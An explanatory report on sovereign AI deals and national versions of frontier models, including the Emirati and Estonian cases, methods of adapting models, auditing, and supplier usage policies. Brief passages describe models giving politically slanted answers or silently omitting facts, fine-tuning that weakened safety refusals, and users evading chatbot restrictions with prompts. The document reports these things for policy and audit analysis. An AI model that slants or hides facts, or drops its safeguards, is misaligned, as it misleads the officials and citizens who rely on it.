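# Sovereign AI partnerships and custom frontier models for foreign governments

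## What foreign governments buy under the name of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state hosts, adapts or controls to some degree. The label covers both a supercomputer in a national laboratory and a chatbot for schoolchildren that follows the local curriculum. Often a foreign company built the model and still owns it, and the government has bought some mixture of machines, legal guarantees and access. Most of the sellers are American, and their customers range from Estonia to the United Arab Emirates. The terms of sale affect what those governments can do with AI to their own citizens and to rival states.

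### Why most governments buy

The most sought-after product in this trade is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes in reply to a given input. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts the next piece of text badly. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further to shape how it answers and what it refuses. This step is called post-training. The weights then stay fixed until the next version. Running the finished model on new requests is called inference.

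A country can host inference for a model that it had no part in training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, while inference, which is running the trained model to answer users' questions, can be done in a much smaller installation. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the supplier. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models.

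Few countries have the computing power, data, engineers and money to train a frontier model. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, gives a mid-2025 estimate that 90 per cent of the world's computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. In South Korea, which is rich and determined to build its own models, a consortium under SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch with government funding, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About two-thirds of the national models that other countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Size is only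 a rough guide to ability, but the CNAS researchers also judge that all of these home-grown models lag far behind the frontier.

A weaker model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Such a model may be the right choice for a narrow task with sensitive data, but a government that wants the strongest general model has to get it from someone else.

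### The goods

A government buying sovereign AI can get roughly four things: computing capacity inside the country, data governed by local law, access to a model, and a national version of that model. Many contracts combine them.

Computing capacity is the most tangible thing governments buy. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, sells what it calls AI factories, which are complete data centre designs with chips, networking and software. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries by June 2026, often with the national telephone company as its partner. A government can also order capacity through a cloud company. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement sponsors a sovereign AI cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion, which runs on more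 than 4,000 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre. The data centre is in the emirate, so Abu Dhabi no longer relies on a distant one. But the chips and the cloud platform are American, and the emirate depends on the firms that equip and run the site.

When a minister announces that the nation's data "stays at home", the government may have bought any of several levels of protection. A law or contract may require a company to store records inside the country, which *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) calls localisation. A foreign company may still be able to read and manage those records. The paper defines data sovereignty more strictly, as full legal control over both the records and the technology that stores and processes them. Cloud companies sell several grades of protection between the two, up to systems with no outside connection.

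Access means the right to use a model that the supplier still owns. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier of OpenAI's chatbot. In Australia, OpenAI has a partnership with the data-centre company NEXTDC, which plans a A$7 billion campus in Sydney where OpenAI's most advanced models could run. In Germany, OpenAI is working with SAP and its subsidiary Delos to reach government agencies through a local cloud. Governments can also trade something other than money for access. Iceland provided high-quality Icelandic data, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

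A national version is a model or chatbot adapted to one country's language, law, institutions or political outlook. Governments can get one in two ways. The first is OpenAI's approach, which keeps a single global model and adapts its behaviour for the customer. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia, where a ChatGPT for students incorporates the national curriculum and teaching methods. The second is to download an open-weight model and train it further on local text. As of June 2026, CNAS could identify the underlying model in 25 national projects, 14 of which used Llama. The second approach gives a government a weaker model but much more control, because it has the weights and can change the model again without asking permission.

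### From Nvidia's campaign to OpenAI for Countries

Nvidia, the chip company, did much to popularize the phrase "sovereign AI", though officials had worried about dependence on foreign technology long before chatbots. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own. The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* describes his pitch as a system trained on domestic data, in line with national values, on local infrastructure. Huang repeated it at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to Business Day's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). By then he had met leaders in seven countries within six months, including Canada and Vietnam. Caulfield's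 *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the Dubai event, says Huang assured developing countries that the infrastructure was neither very costly nor very hard to build.

Nvidia's definition at the time was demanding. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, also on the company's blog, defined the term as a nation's ability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". In remarks quoted in VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories*, Huang warned that countries should not export their knowledge and culture for somebody else to resell AI back to them. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this view, since a country that builds its own AI needs its own chips, and sovereign AI now reportedly brings the company about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that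 once sovereignty becomes a product, the seller gets to define it. By August 2026 Nvidia had edited its account of the Dubai speech, replacing "sovereign AI" with the much less demanding "AI adapted for each country".

OpenAI's offer fits the looser wording. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, the data-centre programme it had announced that January with President Trump, Oracle and SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025). The company would help a partner country build data centres, provide its citizens with a customised ChatGPT, keep developing security and safety controls, and set up a national start-up fund with local money and some of OpenAI's. Partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

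OpenAI tied the programme to Washington from the first day. It presented its product as "democratic AI", an alternative to authoritarian versions that governments would use to consolidate power, and promised to coordinate with the US government. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* that the company would work closely with the government, which controls exports, to determine where its technology could go. OpenAI was more explicit in a security paper it issued the same month. The first of the paper's three guiding principles is to extend and maintain American technology leadership, and the third is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. In the paper, OpenAI also reserves the right to approve every person with access to its models and promises a risk review before each new model goes abroad.

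A supplier on good terms with the export-control authorities is more likely to deliver, but the customer is buying sovereignty from a company that has made another country's lead its top priority, and it would be odd to call that independence. OpenAI has been fairly open about the limits. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a conference in Malaysia, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). On the same panel, Kiril Evtimov, technology chief of G42, the leading AI company in the Emirates, recommended open models for some government services where other costs were too high, and added that this was "probably as sovereign as it will get".

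The programme has since expanded beyond data centres. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published in January, lists education, health, skills certificates, cybersecurity, disaster relief and help for start-ups. It counts 11 partner countries in the programme, which is led by George Osborne, the former British finance minister. By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 initiatives, about half involving Stargate and six concerning only education, while OpenAI had shelved its Stargate project in Britain. Two deals from November 2026 show how much agreements under the shared brand now differ. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements, on government services, energy, investment and education. Chile signed a memorandum to explore AI in its science ministry and to train civil servants. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the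 memorandum is non-binding and commits nobody to invest or buy anything. The US Commerce Department nevertheless supports the Chilean deal through its American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an anchor partner.

### How large the trade is

The best count of sovereign AI projects is the CNAS index, whose figures change with each version. The latest version, published in August, covers projects up to June 2026. CNAS includes a project if a government backs it, explicitly ties it to national strategic interests, and puts material public money into domestic computing, models or data. A memorandum without a budget would not qualify, so the index only partly overlaps with OpenAI's list of partners.

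On that definition, there was one project in January 2023. By June 2026 there were 184, in 67 countries and the European Union, including 41 new since the start of the year. Infrastructure accounts for 59 per cent of the total, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Forty per cent of the countries back only one project.

More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases at least one partner is American, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and August versions of the index. Some of that increase may reflect real independence, but some projects may not disclose their foreign suppliers.

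Spending is far more concentrated among countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of all disclosed investment as of June 2026, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These sums are somewhat unreliable because CNAS has to combine announced plans and signed contracts with money that governments have already spent, but the overall pattern probably holds. Huang said in Dubai that the infrastructure was "not that costly", but it has proved expensive for governments that wanted a lot of it.

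The purchases can still be reasonable. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the schemes they examined help keep government records in the country, and that many give local developers their first real access to AI chips. The same schemes also deepen reliance on the companies that sell them. CNAS similarly argues that, for most states, sovereign AI means choosing which dependencies to accept.

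### Who stands between the model and the citizen

A deal of this kind joins at least five parties, and each has a hold on a different part of it.

| Party | Example | What it has a hold on |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The Commerce Department | Export licences, the permission to send controlled chips, software or technology abroad |
| Supplier | OpenAI | The model, its post-training and the usage policy, a published list of what customers may not do |
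| Local operator | G42 in the Emirates | The data centre or service in the host country |
| Host government | Abu Dhabi | Local law, the budget and the choice of what to use the model for |
| Officials and citizens | A food inspector, a pupil | The actual requests, and what people do with the answers |

The last row is easy to forget. In the first pilot under Abu Dhabi's November agreements and the accompanying government programme, AI assists with regulatory checks on food imports while officials keep the final decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Whether inspectors use their own judgment or simply approve the AI's suggestions depends more on their workload and willingness to disagree with it than on the contract.

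These parties can want different answers to the same question, such as "Who owns Dokdo?" Dokdo is the Korean name for a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims. Yew and colleagues recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership as disputed, which clashed with Seoul's official position and spurred Korean efforts to develop national language models. Suppose Seoul had instead bought a national version of ChatGPT for its schools. The host government would want the answer to be "South Korea", with no mention of Japan's claim. OpenAI has said that localising its products may change the language or tone but not the balance of facts, so it would presumably want to keep the Japanese claim in. The US government is allied with both countries and has little reason to want an American product to take sides, although its export powers concern whether the technology may leave the country,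 not the content of its answers. The local operator would want its contract renewed. A teacher would want an answer that matches the textbook, and a pupil might want that too, or might be curious why Japan disagrees.

Nobody gets hurt over the islets, but the same chain carries every other request, including an official's request for a list of everyone who criticised a minister online this week. Each of these deals therefore raises three questions. Which of the supplier's rules still apply when the model is used abroad? Who can enforce them once the model runs on another state's soil and under its law? And how much does the deal add to the harm the state could already do with its own police files, its own programmers and a model anyone can download?

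## How a national version of a model is made and checked

A national version of ChatGPT is mostly the global ChatGPT. The supplier gives the shared model some further training or changes only the software around it. The four usual methods are post-training on local examples, standing instructions, a connected library of national documents, and filters on questions and answers. A national version can combine several of these methods. They differ in who can change the result later and in whether users can detect them.

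### Four ways to adapt one model

Post-training changes the model itself. Suppose a supplier wants a chatbot to write the way people in Abu Dhabi talk rather than in the formal Arabic of newspapers. The original training data included some Gulf Arabic, but the model seldom uses it. The supplier has local speakers write answers to questions or pick the better of two answers, then trains the model further to make answers like those more likely. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's technique, who describes subtle adjustments of this sort that make better use of dialect samples already in the training data.

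The same procedure can change what the model refuses, which facts it puts first and how kindly it describes a ministry, even if nobody intends it to. If civil servants write all the sample answers about public services, the model will probably reproduce some of their opinions of those services along with their vocabulary. Reversing the change takes more training, which requires control of the weights. OpenAI controls ChatGPT's weights, and a government controls the weights of an open-weight model it has downloaded. Users see none of this on the screen, and asking the chatbot is little help because a model's account of its own training is unreliable.

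Post-training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of Meta's Llama 2 models on ordinary instruction-following examples. Both models then complied with more of the harmful test requests. These are old models, and suppliers have had years to work on the problem, so the effect may be smaller today. But a ministry that tunes a model, even on tax forms, should still retest how it handles dangerous requests, because the global model's safety results may not hold for the national version.

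Standing instructions are much cheaper. They are text, usually called a system prompt, that the application puts before every conversation. Examples include "Answer in Estonian", "follow the national curriculum" and "do not discuss the royal family". Whoever runs the application can rewrite the text in an afternoon, and the new version applies from the next conversation. Users normally cannot see the instructions, so they may notice odd behaviour without knowing what caused it.

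How closely a model follows such a sentence depends on its training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the order of precedence in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A small set of hard rules, mostly against serious harm, overrides anything a developer or user writes. Most other behaviour, including objectivity, is a default that the model should keep to unless explicitly instructed otherwise. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover other companies that build chatbots on OpenAI's models, and they can instruct the model to give a one-sided account.

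When a user asks a question, software searches a connected library of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question, and the model answers from those. This suits fees, laws and official forms, which change too often for training to keep the model up to date.

Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot relies on a similar idea. The emirate has translated a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can process. Each of the model's checks is traceable to the governing rule, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text. An official who doubts a result can therefore look up the rule. Whoever maintains the collection can change the model's answers by adding or deleting a file. Citations make this the easiest of the four methods to inspect, but they can't show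 that a document was left out.

Filters work outside the model. A word list, or a separate, smaller model that classifies text as allowed or forbidden, checks the user's question or the model's answer. The filter can block the text, replace it with a prepared message, or only record that somebody asked. The operator can add a new topic within minutes. Users will notice a filter that displays a message or works clumsily. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, for example, users watched it write several sentences on a sensitive subject and then delete them.

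OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, where monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers also shape what people receive. The Spec therefore doesn't cover filters, and a model could follow it fully while the product blocks many of its answers.

### The ChatGPT reported for the Emirates

The best-known attempt at a national version of a frontier model is also one of the least documented. Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT tuned for the United Arab Emirates, which would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions.

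The evidence for these features is uneven. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. It was expected to be fluent in the local dialect, but content restrictions were only a possibility because the parties were still working out the details. The claim that the UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project. It is evidence of what the UAE wanted, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply it.

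OpenAI published its policy on localisation the same day, without mentioning the Emirates. It promises that if the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response will identify the type of information missing and the reason, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also mark any information that OpenAI adds. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting them might get a message that the request breaks local law.

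On paper, OpenAI could not quietly give ChatGPT the monarchy's politics. But its promises cover first-party products that it provides directly to consumers, and a tool for Emirati civil servants, built with G42, might not count as one. In that case, objectivity would be a default that G42 could override with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI's red-line principles against uses such as mass surveillance would still apply. G42 and the Emirati government are separate parties in a contract, but their leadership overlaps. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

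Emirati residents will keep the global ChatGPT, which works there much as it does elsewhere. Where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI plans to comply and tell the user. As Semafor described the plan, the direct readers of the government's version would be officials, which limits how much it could influence public opinion. But officials write briefings, letters and decisions, so a slant in a draft can reach people who don't know a chatbot wrote it.

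Albergotti doubts that governments will find AI easy to censor. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, users can sometimes get around its restrictions with the right prompts, and open models are getting small enough to run on a phone. This argument is good for a dissident with a phone and some technical skill, but weaker for a civil servant whose employer chooses the software and who has no particular reason to suspect it.

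The main public accounts since then report neither a launch nor a cancellation of this version. The collaboration around it has grown a lot. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior Abu Dhabi official dates the emirate's partnership with OpenAI to early 2026, about when Semafor published its story. Neither the state news agency's text on the November agreements nor *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a ChatGPT with an Emirati dialect or outlook. Both describe a five-year agreement under which OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. The companies may have made the special version part of that work, dropped it, or finished it without announcing it.

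By late November the federal government had also opened FedAI, a platform where federal bodies can build and run AI systems inside government infrastructure. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) reports 17 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. One of them, the Emirati company Arabic.AI, has its own Arabic-first language models. An Emirati official may soon use several models from different suppliers in one day, so even a full account of the special ChatGPT would cover only part of the AI output that government staff read.

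### The Estonian version for pupils

Estonia's project uses some of the same methods, and far more of it is public. The country first looked for a European chatbot. Officials negotiated with the French company Mistral but found that its product could not yet do what they wanted, according to The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap*. They then made agreements with OpenAI and Google. The companies may not train their models on pupils' data and must store it in agreed data centres.

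Estonia's education ministry, local university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, into a learning app. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The main change is that the app asks pupils questions instead of giving them the answer. An education ministry official told The Innovator that pupils "didn't like it at all" at first, because they had been using ChatGPT to get quick answers.

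Much of the tailoring seems to consist of standing instructions to the model. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture, and Thian reports that an in-house team at the AI Leap Foundation, which runs the programme, refines the system instructions in response to feedback. The foundation can therefore change how the app behaves without waiting for OpenAI to train a model. Some of the changes are small and useful. For example, a pupil in trouble needs to be referred to local youth services and Estonia's emergency number, 112, rather than 911.

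Adapting a chatbot to a national curriculum involves politics even in a democracy. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which Russian officials dispute. Following the curriculum means taking a side, though the historical evidence supports the Estonian account. An adaptation distorts an answer only if it moves the answer away from the evidence, so an auditor has to know the subject and can't just count the differences between two versions.

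Outsiders have several ways to examine the Estonian app. The Estonian Language Institute has started a benchmark that scores models on Estonian language, culture and safety. In a presentation, Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, says the programme is extending the benchmark to school subjects (Visak, 2026). He also lists a study of more than 9,000 pupils by the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) puts the number of pupils in the research above 20,000 and has committed to publishing the findings. OpenAI is studying its own product, so it helps that two universities are involved.

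The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has also published a risk analysis of the programme and the app, which *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, from TI-Hüpe (AI Leap's Estonian name), summarises for the public. It covers 12 risks, including the reliability of assessment, the role of the teacher, data protection and the future of the Estonian language. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) notes that the foundation commissioned the work. This makes the review less independent, but commissioning and publishing an analysis of the programme's risks is better than doing neither.

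The most important protection comes from Estonian law rather than the software. Visak told Thian that pupils treat the chatbot partly as a diary and mix homework with personal matters. A recent law classes these conversations as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the pupil's explicit consent, even when a pupil has written something worrying. Another government could buy the same app without passing the same law. The first group of countries in OpenAI's education programme includes Kazakhstan, Jordan and the UAE as well as Estonia.

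### One question, five answers

Suppose an Emirati official, preparing a briefing for a foreign visitor, asks why the UAE has no political parties. A fair answer would explain that the state does not allow them, that the rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, and that the Federal National Council is advisory and voters choose only half its members. It would also give the government's case, which rests on stability and consultation, and mention that the authorities later jailed some of those who petitioned in 2011 for an elected parliament.

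The table shows how each method could change that answer. The results are hypothetical, and nobody has reported them from a real Emirati system.

| Method | What the official might read | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | A fluent account of stability and consultation, with half a sentence on "some criticism" | A comparison with an unadapted model |
| Standing instructions | A polite offer to help with government services instead | The change of subject, though not the instruction behind it |
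| Connected documents | An accurate summary of the constitution, with citations and nothing about the petition | The list of sources, if the reader asks what is missing from it |
| Filter without a notice | An error message | Very little, since it looks like a fault |
| Filter with a notice | A statement that local law restricts part of the answer | The notice itself |

Refusals mislead the least, although they get the most attention in arguments about censorship. An official who gets a refusal knows that there is something to look up. The slanted answer in the first row is worse because it is mostly true and reads well, so the official will probably paste it into the briefing. The answer from connected documents is harder to judge. A chatbot for permits doesn't need a file on the 2011 petition, so the file may be missing only because the chatbot has a narrow job. If the government presents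 the same chatbot as a general assistant, the missing file counts as an omission.

A notice helps only if it is specific. An official who reads "This request is restricted" learns only that a rule exists. Under OpenAI's standard for ChatGPT, the notice should also give the type of information left out and the reason. That is possible only if someone has identified the omission. A filter can trigger a message when it blocks something, but a model that learned in post-training to leave out the petition has no record of the omission.

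### What tests of existing models have found

Researchers have measured political refusals mainly in Chinese models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how four Chinese models and five American ones answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

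The pattern held when the researchers asked in English as well as in Chinese. A model might avoid a subject because censors had already removed it from the Chinese web pages in the training data, without any decision by the developer. But English text contains plenty about the same events, so gaps in the data explain silence in English less convincingly. Deliberate adjustment after the original training fits better, though the test cannot prove it.

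Omissions are harder to count than refusals. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied, Buyl and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official UN languages. They distinguished hard censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves out or plays down important facts. They found both kinds across the models, including Western ones, mostly in what the developer's home audience would read. An auditor who tests a national version only in English could easily miss this censorship.

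Neither study tested the Gulf's own models, such as Falcon and Jais from Abu Dhabi or ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, or any model that an American supplier had adapted for a foreign government. The Chinese results show that developers can build a state's political limits into a capable model. They don't show how often OpenAI would agree to do this for a customer, since a Chinese company answers to its own government's law and OpenAI has publicly promised the opposite for ChatGPT. Any figure for political slant in the Emirati version would be a guess.

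### What an auditor would need

An audit of a national version has to begin with the exact product that people use, including its instructions, documents and filters. Testing the global ChatGPT is not enough, partly because it may run a different model. When OpenAI began running ChatGPT inside the UAE for business and education customers, the local service supported only GPT-5.2 and lacked several features, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. An auditor would have to record the model and its settings on the day of the test.

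The auditor would then put the same questions to the national version and to an unadapted one. Each question needs many repetitions, because an unchanged model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. The questions should be asked in both the local dialect and English, and should include some about foreign politics to show how the model treats subjects its customer does not care about. The auditor's location also matters, because the global ChatGPT follows Emirati law inside the Emirates. Two versions tested in Abu Dhabi might therefore share an omission that a comparison with London would reveal.

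OpenAI's published Model Spec Evals are a starting point for such work. They are test scenarios that check how well models follow the Spec, and the company uses them to compare its own models over time. OpenAI designed them to cover as much of the Spec as possible with few examples, so they test each part only lightly. An audit for the UAE would need hundreds of questions about the country, and people who know it well enough to spot what an answer leaves out.

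Testing from outside can show that an answer has changed, but seldom why. To find the cause, an auditor needs the text of the standing instructions, a list of the connected documents, the filter's categories and some account of the post-training examples. A dated record of changes is just as important, since an operator can add an instruction the day after the auditor leaves. Suppliers would reasonably object to publishing all of this, because a published filter is easier to evade and post-training data is a trade secret. They could still show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor publish the conclusions.

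Testing a version that only officials use is not technically difficult, but outsiders have no account to test it with. They can audit it only if the government invites them, or if the supplier does and its contract allows that. A government that wanted its chatbot to follow a political line would be the least likely to invite them. A confidential inspection would still be useful, but readers would have to trust that the inspectors saw the version officials use and not a cleaned-up copy. Journalists can sometimes learn about such a version through a leak, and what the public knows about the Emirati version's politics comes from unnamed people who talked to a reporter.

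## The usage rules that come with the model

A foreign government that takes a model from an American supplier also accepts the supplier's rules. Some of these rules are promises to the public about how the model will behave. Others are conditions on the customer, which a large customer may be able to renegotiate. This section starts with OpenAI's localisation statement of February 2026, because OpenAI has published the most about national versions.

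### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

OpenAI applies its red-line principles to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. It will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It will not let anyone use them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

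OpenAI's promises about the balance of facts, visible notices and easy access to safety-critical information cover only services it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They protect the person reading the answer, while the red lines mostly limit what a customer can do to people with the model.

It is unclear whether these protections cover an official in a ministry, because OpenAI's wording varies. The February statement refers to first-party products offered "directly to consumers", while OpenAI wrote in March of "first-party deployments like ChatGPT", without mentioning consumers. If OpenAI itself ran a chatbot for Emirati ministries, the March wording might cover it. If G42 ran the chatbot on OpenAI's model, neither wording would. An official's protection against a slanted answer could therefore depend on which company operates the service, and the official may not know which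 one does.

OpenAI gives developers more freedom to steer a model's point of view than it gives itself, for good reasons. A bank's chatbot should recommend the bank's own accounts, and a debate-coaching chatbot should be able to argue one side. A government that builds a chatbot is formally just another developer, but it also runs the police and may employ the person asking the question.

### The Emirati requests under these promises

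Albergotti reported that the features included the local dialect, speech restrictions, and a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Of these three, the dialect doesn't conflict with either set of promises.

Speech restrictions are a harder case. A ministry that disliked a subject could not get it removed from the consumer ChatGPT without a law against it. In a version for officials, the red lines don't require a restriction to be based on a law or disclosed to users. OpenAI could still object that an undisclosed restriction manipulates people or erodes civic participation, but it would struggle to make that case if a chatbot declined to discuss political parties with a customs officer.

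The political line would break the consumer promises, but OpenAI's rules would probably allow it in a version for officials. Civil servants draft speeches that argue the government's case, and helping them do so is hardly a severe harm. The red line on manipulation would apply more clearly if the ministry used the same model to write thousands of posts under the names of invented citizens.

The division works worst when a government builds a public service on OpenAI's model. If the ministry puts its officials' chatbot into an app where residents renew their visas and ask about the law, the users are ordinary consumers, but OpenAI's consumer promises still do not apply because the product belongs to the government. Residents could then get a more balanced answer from ChatGPT than from their own government's app, even though both use the same model. OpenAI could close this gap by extending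 the notice requirement to any public service that a government builds on its models.

### What the usage policies ban

A supplier's usage policy binds the customer even when the model would comply with a request. The current versions of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) both took effect in November. Governments that buy the standard service are subject to the same rules as everyone else.

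| Use | OpenAI, in effect from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, in effect from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No monitoring or profiling of people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation; no real-time biometric identification in public; no social scoring | No tracking of people's movements, online activity or communications without consent, live or from stored data; no predictive policing |
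| Censorship | No ban by name; a general ban on interfering with people's exercise of human rights | No analysing or identifying content to censor for a government |
| Influence operations | No deception, political campaigning, lobbying or election interference | No fake people, accounts or news outlets; no concealed sponsorship; no building tools for such campaigns |
| Weapons | No development, procurement or use, including conventional weapons | No development, design or testing; no software for targeting or fire control |
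| Cyber operations | No damaging or breaking into other people's systems | No unauthorised access, malware or interception tools; authorised security work is allowed |
| Exceptions for governments | Case by case, for one partner, one use and stated conditions | By contract, fitted to the customer's mission and legal powers |
| Foreign governments | Eligible; several allies already have special cyber access | The clause does not exclude them |

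The two policies differ most on censorship. A government that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick out posts for deletion would break a specific rule. With an OpenAI model, someone would have to argue that the deletions interfere with human rights, which the government would surely dispute. Anthropic's rule covers some ways of restricting a national version more clearly than others. It would clearly prohibit a filter that used Claude to sort text into allowed and forbidden for a ministry, but it is less clear whether it would prohibit a standing instruction to avoid one topic.

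Anthropic wrote its new section on influence operations in response to cases it had found. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Earlier versions of the policy already banned this, but the rules were scattered over several sections. The new section focuses on concealment, so a ministry could probably publish one-sided but accurate material under its own name but not through an invented news agency.

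Google and Microsoft compete for many of the same government customers. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. These are statements of company principle, which are broader and looser than a usage policy.

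Both usage policies also limit automated decisions about individuals. OpenAI requires human review before a system takes a high-stakes action in areas such as migration or essential government services. Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot nominally meets this rule because officials make the final decision. Anthropic requires more in its high-risk areas, which include public benefits and immigration status. A qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved, so a resident who loses a benefit would know to ask how the software reached its recommendation.

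Some rules protect the supplier's business. Unless a contract allows it, OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' answers to train a model that could replace OpenAI's. A government that hoped to use ChatGPT to improve its home-grown model would therefore need OpenAI's permission. This helps OpenAI keep customers, because it is harder for them to buy access now and become independent later. OpenAI links the rule to safety, since a model that copies another's abilities may not copy its safeguards.

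OpenAI also bans unsolicited safety testing. The company has good reason to stop strangers from probing its safeguards, but the wording could discourage an outside audit of a national version. A researcher who asks a chatbot 300 questions about Emirati politics is probably not testing safety in OpenAI's sense, though a cautious university lawyer might still want written confirmation.

### Exceptions for government customers

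Much of what a state does would break these policies if a private customer did it. Police monitor suspects without their consent, and armies buy weapons. Both suppliers therefore make exceptions, and neither limits them to the United States.

OpenAI must review and approve in advance any use of its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. It judges these requests under principles it published in July 2026. OpenAI says there that it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. The principles do not rule out intelligence work, offensive military operations or help with targeting. OpenAI prioritises the United States and its allies, but acknowledges that some important partners may not "fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those partners, strategic alignment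 counts but is not enough on its own, and OpenAI also considers human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use.

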